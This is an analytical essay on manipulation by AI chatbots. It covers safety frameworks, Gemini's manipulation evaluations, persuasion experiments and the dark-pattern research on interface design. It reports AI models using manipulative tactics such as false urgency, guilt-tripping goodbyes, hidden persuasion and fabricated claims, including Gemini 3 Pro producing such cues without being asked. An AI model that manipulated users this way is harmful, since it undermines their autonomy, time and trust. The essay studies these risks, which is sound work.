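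The framework also recommends how well a developer should protect a model's weights, since anyone who steals them may be able to remove the safeguards. Using a scale from the research organisation RAND, Google recommended level 2 for manipulation in 2025 and raised this to "2+" in 2026, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. It also recommends 2+ for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and levels 3 and 4 for the two capability levels in AI research.

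### Slow harm at Google and at OpenAI

Google DeepMind gives two reasons for not asking for stronger security against the theft of a manipulative model. It says the harm would have a "lower velocity" and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. In its view, both reasons count against security measures that would substantially slow innovation.

OpenAI's fifth criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI probably excluded persuasion partly because its harms are slow. Google's framework uses the same slowness to limit how much a developer should spend on guarding the weights, but it keeps the tests and the safety case. OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five criteria, so slowness alone can take a risk off its list and exempt it from the testing and release rules for listed risks. If both companies were wrong about how fast manipulation does damage,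 Google would at least have a series of past measurements to review.

Google's concession is also smaller than it sounds, because Google gave manipulation the same security level as biological weapons. Its reason for the biological weapons level is different: the poorly resourced groups that would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model.

The argument from slowness is stronger for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers than for stolen model weights. If the chatbot does harm slowly, the company has time to receive complaints and change it. The company can't recall stolen weights, so slowness then helps only if the social defences work without the developer. Google doesn't say what those defences are. They might include banks' fraud checks and election reporting, though manipulation that its victims never notice could get past both.

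### The tests on Gemini

Axios asked Google what it was doing to limit the danger, and a spokesperson pointed to continued tracking and a new set of evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave results from two of these evaluations, one for efficacy and one for propensity.

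For the efficacy test, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online panel. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to win them over to a set position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 saw flashcards with common arguments about the same topic. Google recorded how far people's opinions moved on a numeric scale and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

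It then compared the groups using an odds ratio. In a made-up example, if 40 out of 100 chatbot users changed their minds, their odds of changing were 40 to 60. If 25 out of 100 flashcard readers did, their odds were 25 to 75. The first odds are twice the second, so the odds ratio is 2.

Both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, by statistically significant margins. The difference between the two models was not significant. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level and that the results "did not near alert thresholds". It did not state what odds ratio would have triggered an alert, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the threshold the results were.

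The result gives some reassurance that there was no sudden jump in ability, but a study with a few hundred participants could easily miss a modest improvement from one model to the next. The scores also include fair persuasion, and signing a petition is far less serious than severe harm, so somebody has to judge what size of effect in the study would correspond to disaster outside it. For cyberattacks, Google had a second, more realistic set of challenges, which the manipulation chapter lacks. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyberattack alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, but it failed all 13 in the second set.

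For the propensity test, Google DeepMind had another chatbot play a user with a decision to make, and counted the manipulative cues in Gemini's replies and in the transcripts from the human study. Gemini 3 Pro produced such cues more often than its predecessor, both when instructed to persuade and when its only task was to help the user decide. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, and promised to keep monitoring it and to explore further mitigations.

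The increase mattered little for the threshold, because Google relies mainly on efficacy to judge misuse. Google also explains that a framework about capabilities covers outcome harms, not process harms. For product design, however, the increase in the neutral condition is probably the most important finding in the chapter, because a model that Google had trained and was about to offer to the public produced those cues without any threat actor asking for them.

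Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This is evidence about whether the model will help malicious users, but provides little evidence about how well it can change people's minds.

Google has since given manipulation much more space. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about eleven pages to its assessment against the manipulation level, roughly twice as many as to the equivalent assessment for weapons of mass destruction. The chapter also covers threat models and independent external testing. The separate chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

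### The other developers

Other companies have mostly agreed with Google that biological weapons and cyberattacks belong in a safety framework, but have disagreed about manipulation. xAI, which makes the Grok models, comes closest to Google's position. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three "dual-use" capabilities that the company assessed under its own framework, along with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

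Anthropic left persuasion out of the thresholds in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but thought the capability was too poorly understood to make commitments about. A year later, Google set a provisional threshold for manipulation and gave a similar reason for calling it exploratory.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025, and none of them included manipulation. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The other two covered similar risks, plus advanced autonomy in Microsoft's case and automated AI research in Amazon's. Companies revise these documents often, so each row of the table is accurate only for the date given.

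| Developer | Document | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | One critical level, marked exploratory |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 System Card, April 2026 | Assessed as a dual-use capability |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Absent from both lists of risks |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Listed as a systemic risk, without capability tiers |
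| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0, October 2024 | No threshold; persuasion mentioned as a possible risk |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Not among its risk areas |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Not among its risk areas |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Not among its risk areas |

A company without a manipulation threshold may still address the risk. The European code of practice lists harmful manipulation, so developers that signed its safety chapter have to assess it even if their own frameworks leave it out.

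### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic addresses manipulation more directly in its constitution, a public statement of how it wants Claude to behave and why. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic considers it a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence them.

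These rules combine several of the philosophers' accounts. The warning sign concerns hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues' account does, while the rule about accurate emotional appeals is closer to Noggle's. The sulky goodbye might not trigger the warning sign, but it would probably break the rule about emotional appeals.

Anthropic also addresses engagement, which capability thresholds do not cover. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because Claude does them good and not out of compulsion. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

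The rules also apply to Anthropic's business customers. A company that builds on Claude can give it a different name and personality and restrict what it talks about, but cannot turn it against users' basic interests, for example by having it create false urgency or exploit their emotions. A companion app could therefore have a lonely character, but the character could not guilt-trip users at bedtime. These rules are closer to the design framing than anything in Google's threshold, because they cover the possibility that the company offering the product may want the manipulation. However, they only describe intended behaviour and set no failure rate at which Anthropic would have to hold a model back.

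## How well models change minds in experiments and outside them

A manipulation threshold like Google's can only work if someone can measure how much a model changes what people believe and do. Researchers mostly measure this by paying people to talk to a chatbot and comparing their opinions before and after. In these experiments, current models are very persuasive, even more so than champion debaters. Evidence from elections, influence campaigns and one long field test suggests much smaller effects, and researchers disagree about how reassuring this is.

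### Nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues published the most complete study of manipulation in March 2026, expanding on the results in Gemini 3 Pro's safety report. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a policy such as live facial recognition by the police. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and one with less risk of side effects.

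The researchers then tried to move each person towards one side. About a third talked to Gemini instructed to manipulate them, about a third talked to Gemini given only a hidden goal, and the rest read cards arguing for the chosen side. The experiments therefore compare a biased chatbot with one-sided cards, not with a neutral source.

Afterwards participants gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a switch when someone crossed the midpoint to the side Gemini or the cards had argued for. They counted a strengthened view when someone who began neutral or already on that side moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. To test whether people would act, they let participants sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and give up some of a bonus payment to support a campaign group, back their investment plan or try the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements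 were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal only | Gemini told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
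| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. On health, the version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health made it stick closely to its script. Participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful on health.

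But the health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 59% of people strengthened their views in health, compared with 49% in finance. Health looks safer than finance when the model is judged by its lead over the cards, but only because the health cards did so well. A company that uses this measure can therefore change a model's score by changing the cards.

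Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more willing to act in the health and policy experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. The efficacy test in Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro used a British panel, so its results may not apply well to users in India.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions of Gemini differed significantly on none of the policy outcomes and on only one of the four finance outcomes. In health, however, the version instructed to manipulate got 55% of people to switch,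 compared with 41% for the other.

Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when Gemini cast doubt on the people and institutions around them or disparaged some other group. These are only correlations. Gemini might, for instance, have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

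The counts of tactics are also rough. On a small sample of replies, the language model's labels agreed with human experts' labels only slightly more often than they would have by chance (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts and ordinary raters agreed even less.

### What a threshold based on these tests would miss

Efficacy scores include fair persuasion, which may account for much of the effect in the finance results. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to Gemini may have helped people understand the technical details better than cards could. If so, some of the largest effects in the study came from something like teaching. A threshold based on this measure would not distinguish a financial tutor from a swindler who influenced the same number of people.

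Comparing the two versions of Gemini gets closer to isolating the effect of manipulation, since both were trying to persuade. The difference between them was usually small, which suggests that most of Gemini's persuasive effect in these experiments did not depend on the listed tactics. The tactics could still be harmful, since process harm does not depend on whether the persuasion succeeds.

The researchers also did not test companionship, romance or mental health, which they list as subjects for later work. Their participants had one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot about a subject such as rail investment. The woman with the companion app talks to a character she knows, perhaps every night, and the app is designed to keep her talking, not to change her opinion. A model could score low in all nine experiments and still be very good at keeping her up late.

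### Debaters, canvassers and voters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the work. In the first three experiments, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

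The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2.

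Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed it to a debater's pace, with messages of about 50 words that took a minute and a half to arrive. Without those limits, the models wrote nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

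The total number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also nearly unable to tell when their partner was making things up. How strongly they suspected lying had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false.

This makes it hard to say whether the AI was persuading people fairly. Rational persuasion relies on facts and evidence, but nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to argue back. If manipulation includes weakening someone's reasoning, the volume of claims alone might count, even if no single sentence is unfair, and a search for guilt trips and false urgency would miss it.

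The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of less than a pound may be poor evidence about ordinary donations. That seems right, since it is easy to give away a few pence that one has only just received.

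Most of the effect on opinions later wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters for products that people use daily.

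Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during real election campaigns by randomly assigning people in the US, Canada and Poland to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). According to Simon, the conversations shifted people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and relevant facts and evidence accounted for most of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effect at several times that of a typical political advertisement. These voters had a real choice coming up, so the result is hard to dismiss as people changing their answers about a policy they had never thought about. But the researchers arranged the conversations, which a campaign can't do.

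### Attention, trust and reach

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part of influence and that getting someone's attention is much harder. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read what the chatbot writes. Tadepalli calls persuasion in this setting "easy-mode persuasion" and contrasts it with canvassing, where the canvasser has to start talking before the person closes the door.

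In the 2026 US midterm elections, a few campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations.

Reaching people also costs money, even when AI makes the writing almost free. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving of a quarter to a half is worthwhile, but far smaller than OpenAI feared in 2023, when its threat model assumed that AI would make skilled persuasion almost free.

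The argument about trust is weaker. Tadepalli says that participants in experiments treat the AI as a trusted source by default, which suggests people would be warier outside experiments. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, research so far has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports an effect in the opposite direction. In these studies, people talked with a language model about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but half believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more open to its position. Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to change an AI's opinion because they think it is fixed. This effect would help a chatbot that someone has chosen to talk to, but an anonymous social media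 account would probably gain nothing from it.

Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader. This estimate uses a broad definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships and capturing attention as well as winning arguments. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

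But Linch also notes that experiments can understate what a model can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the live Reddit forum, the accounts reached the 98th percentile. They also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Someone who uses AI for fraud or propaganda won't follow research ethics either. The Zurich result doesn't show that models can get people's attention, though, because people on ChangeMyView have asked for an argument.

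### How much an absence of visible effects proves

Tadepalli goes further than Linch and concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. Tadepalli cites the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. They also did worse than the polls predicted, by about four points in key races, whereas effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing in their favour. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

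This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect. If any party had possessed something like the "country-wide change agent" in OpenAI's old framework, the results would probably have looked different. It is rather poor evidence against smaller effects. If the texting campaign changed the vote of one in five of the 340 people who talked longest, that would be 68 votes out of 100,000, or 0.07 percentage points. Sixty-eight votes can decide a local election, but nobody could detect a change that small in polls that were wrong by four points.

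The spending figures and the Republicans' defeat are also weak evidence about chatbots, because they concern AI-generated advertisements, while the strongest experimental results concern conversations. Nor does the defeat show that the messages had no effect, since the party might have lost by more without them.

OpenAI's reports also have a selection problem, because OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and the most effective ones may be the hardest to catch. This argument needs care, since it could excuse any lack of evidence. It is a reason to run experiments in which researchers know who was exposed to the influence and who was not, instead of waiting for signs of influence to appear.

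### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment of this kind during the summer before the midterms. They built a general-purpose chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used a normal version. At the end, some of these users also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in earlier experiments.

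Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), while a single conversation with open persuasion shifted them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The smaller effect was barely statistically significant on the opinion scale and was not significant on the ballot measure.

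One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it relates to jobs and money, which people ask chatbots about fairly often. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the product. Even then, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned.

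Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. The instructions raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had changed their views as much as people did after an open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. A passing mention in a chat about something else is probably a weak argument. The hidden persuasion took up 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 words in a typical open conversation.

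Timing made the gap look larger than it was, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the hidden persuasion had happened weeks earlier and may have worn off. Among people whose conversations in the last 24 hours had included an opening for the subject, the estimated effect of actually receiving the persuasion was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting this comparison causally, because the users' own behaviour determined who was in the group.

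They also argue that hidden persuasion would drive away a company's customers. Users in the persuasion group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted it about as much as the other users did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks, so the evidence for lost customers is so far only users' predictions about themselves.

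A determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues, who changed only the system prompt, told the chatbot to be restrained, and did not train a model to be persuasive. On the other hand, they paid people to use the product and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views. They expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects, but note that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

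Finding an opportunity to persuade is mainly a problem for political persuasion. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations because users seldom gave it an opening. A companion app designed to keep people talking has an opening every time a user says goodnight, and it already has the user's attention and probably much of their trust. The arguments of Simon, Tadepalli and Linch therefore apply most strongly to a stranger trying to change someone's vote, and much less to a product that person opens every evening.

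### A field test for manipulation

Testing the companion app properly would require some features of the study by Velez and colleagues: people using a product for their own purposes, random assignment to different versions, and several weeks of use. It would also require a version that pursues the same goal honestly. One group might get a plain goodnight, another an accurate reason to stay ("we were halfway through your cover letter"), and a third the sulky line. If researchers compared only the plain and sulky versions, they could not separate the effect of guilt from the effect of giving any reason at all.

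Researchers would have to measure outcomes that matter to users, such as time, money and sleep, as well as their opinions. They could also tell users afterwards how the app had tried to keep them from leaving, and ask whether they were glad they stayed. The answers would show whether people accept the influence once they can see it, though they would not settle whether the app's line was manipulative.

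Such a test would have to be large. Velez and colleagues estimated a 1-point effect on the ballot measure, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of 1.36 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point effect by the usual statistical standard, a study needs a standard error of about 0.36 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that would take roughly fourteen times as many people, or about 37,000.

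Few university researchers could recruit that many people, but a large chatbot company could do it in an afternoon. If its product already contains a guilt-inducing goodbye message, the company can remove it for a random half of its users and see what changes, without exposing anyone to extra manipulation.

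## How design research explains manipulation

Product design researchers routinely compare versions of one product, as a field test of the companion app would. In the late 1990s, while studying health games and calorie counters, they began asking how computers influence people. They assumed that a machine can't want anything, so any persuasion by a machine must start with a person.

### Three sources of intent

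The field was first called captology. BJ Fogg of Stanford University made the word from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg (1997) presented it in *Captology* at a conference on human-computer interaction.

A year later, Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as an attempt to change what people do, feel or think. An attempt requires an intention. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them to, unless an umbrella manufacturer somehow caused the rain. Since machines have no intentions of their own, Fogg argued, a computer can only inherit an intention to persuade from someone. He listed three sources:

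- **The maker.** A company designs a video game to teach children good health habits. Fogg called this intent endogenous.
- **Whoever supplies the technology to others.** A mother gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become better organised. This intent is exogenous.
- **The user.** Someone buys a calorie counter to change their own eating. This intent is autogenous.

One product can have several sources of intent. The woman with the companion app may have downloaded it to feel less lonely in the evenings, while the company wanted long sessions. For most of the hour, the app serves both purposes. The two purposes conflict only at bedtime, when the sulky line serves the company's purpose but not hers.

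Fogg concluded that a computer's persuasive nature "does not reside with the object itself". Capability tests rest on nearly the opposite assumption, since they measure what a model can do regardless of who offers it to whom. If Fogg is right, an assessment of a persuasive product should start with who chose to make it persuasive and why.

Fogg also thought researchers would learn little from comparing computers with other media, because a finding that a program persuades more people than a pamphlet holds only for that program and that pamphlet. The Gemini experiments had this problem when unusually persuasive cards made the model look weak on health. Fogg recommended comparing one aspect of a technology with another, and measuring behaviour rather than attitudes.

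Fogg's reliance on intention leaves out side effects. Atkinson (2006), reviewing his later book, proposed the word "compusuasion" for changes in behaviour or attitudes that a persuasive design causes without anyone intending them, a category that would include unplanned sycophancy.

### Ethical tests for designers

Fogg's ethical test was to ask who gains and who loses. When a slot machine uses animation and stories to make gambling more compelling, the manufacturer and the casino gain, while the players lose money and time. When a program encourages children to eat vegetables, everybody probably gains.

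In 1999 Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed more detailed tests of a designer's motives, methods and results. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) lists their principles as privacy, disclosure, accuracy and a "golden" principle. Designers should respect users' privacy as they do their own, say what they are trying to achieve and how, and never misinform people to persuade them. Under the golden principle, they should never persuade people of anything they would not agree to be persuaded of themselves.

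The sulky goodbye does badly on these tests. "I'll just sit here on my own" is inaccurate if the software does nothing between messages, and a note saying that the company added the line to lengthen sessions would probably ruin its effect. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also held designers responsible for any outcome they could reasonably have predicted, even if they didn't intend it. This covers much of what Fogg's account leaves out, because lost sleep is a predictable result of making people feel guilty about going to bed.

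However, the tests depend heavily on the designers' honesty. A designer who loves companion apps might sincerely be happy for an app to act sulky toward them. The disclosure principle also allows an exception where openness would undermine an otherwise ethical goal, which most companies could claim because they consider their goals ethical.

### From persuasive technology to dark patterns

Harry Brignull, a designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Fogg had mostly described technology with good purposes, but Brignull collected examples of dark patterns in a public "Hall of Shame". He gave the types memorable names, such as "roach motel" for a service that is easy to join and hard to leave.

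Gray and colleagues gathered 118 examples that designers, journalists and ordinary users had shared, mostly on social media and blogs. They found that Brignull's list mixed methods with results, and sorted the examples by the designer's strategy instead. Gray and colleagues identified five strategies, which their project site, UXP2's *The dark side of UX Design*, describes with further examples:

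- **Nagging** interrupts users repeatedly with something they did not come to do.
- **Obstruction** makes a task harder than it needs to be, to discourage people from completing it.
- **Sneaking** hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the user.
- **Interface interference** makes some options more prominent than others.
- **Forced action** requires users to do something extra before they can get what they want.

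Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) then looked for what known dark patterns have in common. In their account, a dark pattern changes either the choices people have or the information they have about those choices. They list six attributes, which Colin Gray reproduced in slides published by the Dutch consumer and competition authority (ACM, 2023).

### One cancellation screen

Suppose a man pays $12 a month for a streaming service and clicks "Cancel subscription". The next screen shows a large orange button, "Keep my plan", above small grey text reading "Continue cancelling". A box offers him three months at half price, next to a five-minute countdown and a $30 plan that hardly anyone buys. The grey text leads to a phone number that staff answer only on weekdays, although business customers can cancel online.

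| Attribute | What it alters | On this screen |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric: some choices are harder to make than others | Choices | Staying takes one click on a large button; leaving starts with small grey text |
| Restrictive: a choice is missing | Choices | He can't cancel online |
| Disparate treatment: one group gets worse options | Choices | Business customers can cancel online |
| Covert: users can't see how the influence works | Choices | The $30 plan is there to make the offer look cheap |
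| Deceptive: the design creates a false belief | Information | The clock starts again if he reloads the page |
| Information hiding: the design obscures or delays necessary facts | Information | Nothing tells him that he can keep watching until the end of the month he has paid for |

In Gray and colleagues' terms, the phone call is obstruction, the grey text is interface interference, and the missing information is sneaking. The analysis doesn't require measuring how persuasive the company is in general. Each row of the table describes something the company can change, and an investigator could ask who approved it.

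But the attributes only describe how a screen steers people. Someone still has to judge whether the steering harms them, because steering is not always wrong. Most online shops, for example, make the "buy" button larger than the "back" button, and few customers mind. Researchers also disagree about intent. Brignull's definition requires that the designer set out to trick people, whereas the definitions in Californian and European law also cover designs that have that effect without the intent.

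### How common dark patterns are, and how well they work

To count dark patterns on shopping sites, Mathur, Acar and colleagues wrote a program that imitated a shopper (*Dark Patterns at Scale*, 2019). It found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 English-language sites, and tried to add each product to the cart and go to the checkout. The researchers then used software to group the text from these pages into about 10,000 clusters of similar phrases, and searched the clusters for dark patterns.

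"Dark Patterns at Scale" reports 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11% of those it examined. The most common were messages that stock was running low (632) and countdown timers (393). Another 169 were "confirmshaming", which uses shame to steer people away from a choice, such as a refusal button that reads "No thanks, I like paying full price". Of these interface patterns, confirmshaming is probably the most similar to a chatbot sulking when a user says goodbye.

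The true share of sites was probably higher than 11%. The program analysed only text, so it would have missed the orange button, and it visited only product, cart and checkout pages, where a cancellation screen would rarely appear. But the patterns it counted were not necessarily deceptive, since a low-stock message can be true and useful. The researchers checked patterns such as timers and stock messages by revisiting sites every four hours for five days. They found 234 deceptive patterns on 183 sites, or 1.6% of the total, which is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than the 11% figure.

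Mathur and colleagues also found 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns. In those cases, both companies chose the pattern, because one wrote it and the other installed it. A chatbot's developer and deployer can share responsibility in a similar way.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how well such designs work. In one experiment, they offered participants a plan to protect their data and guard against identity theft. The control group could simply accept or decline. A mild version recommended accepting and added an extra screen for people who wanted to decline. An aggressive version also made them sit through more information about identity theft before they could decline.

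In the control group, 11% accepted, compared with 26% of those who saw the mild version and 42% of those who saw the aggressive one, according to slides that Strahilevitz presented to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022). If participants who quit partway through are counted as refusals, the figures are 11%, 25% and 37%, which implies that about one in eight people quit during the aggressive version.

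Because every group received the same offer, the differences came from the design. Fogg recommended this kind of comparison. The experiment doesn't show how many people would have kept the plan and paid for it, since the offer was part of the study and the researchers explained this at the end.

The mild design may be more worrying than the aggressive one. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiments as finding that aggressive tactics provoked distrust, while people often failed to notice the subtle ones. Less educated people were more susceptible to the subtle tactics. A company could therefore use the mild design to more than double its sign-ups and receive few complaints.

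### When nobody wrote the sentence

Someone at a company writes the words on its cancellation page, anyone can take a screenshot of the page, and it will probably look the same to the next customer. A chatbot may produce a manipulative sentence that nobody wrote, and may produce it only once, for one person. *AI Watchdog* (2026) similarly contrasts fixed designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, with manipulation that a language model generates in real time and tailors to the user.

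Manipulative responses are much harder to count when they are rare or appear only under certain conditions. Suppose a companion app responds to one goodbye in 50 by making the user feel guilty. A researcher who says goodbye ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing this, and would need about 150 goodbyes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the app does it only after weeks of friendly conversation, short tests might never reveal it. The company could search its logs for these responses, but outsiders usually can't.

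Some of the six attributes also fit conversation poorly. The "restrictive" attribute hardly applies, because a user can type anything instead of choosing from the buttons provided. Deception and hidden information apply easily. Asymmetry applies too, but the options differ in how they feel instead of how they are laid out. The woman with the companion app can leave or stay by typing a few words, but only leaving makes her feel guilty.

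Shi and colleagues made one of the most thorough attempts to extend the idea of dark patterns to chatbots. They define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer users towards things they might not otherwise believe or do. They started with types of dark pattern from earlier research, then compared them with 482 reported incidents from two public databases, adding a new type only when several incidents showed the same behaviour. They ended up with 11 types and matched most of them to older interface patterns.

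| Interface pattern | Counterpart in conversation |
|---|---|
| Obstruction | Long answers and needless questions that prolong the session |
| Sneaking | Undisclosed promotion of a brand within ordinary advice |
| Disguised advertising | One-sided political or cultural views presented as neutral |
| Impersonation | Speaking as a doctor or lawyer without the expertise |
| Tricking people into sharing data | Unprompted personal questions, and profiling users from what they say |
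| Confirmshaming | Excessive flattery, constant agreement, and simulated romance or friendship |

Flattery is only a loose match for confirmshaming, since it makes people feel good rather than bad, but Shi and colleagues argue that praise and intimacy can create similar pressure. A bigger problem is that their definition covers only strategies that are already "manipulative or deceptive", so anyone applying it still needs one of the philosophers' accounts of manipulation. Two of their types, undisclosed training data and hidden reasoning, also seem to be general features of language models more than ways of steering people.

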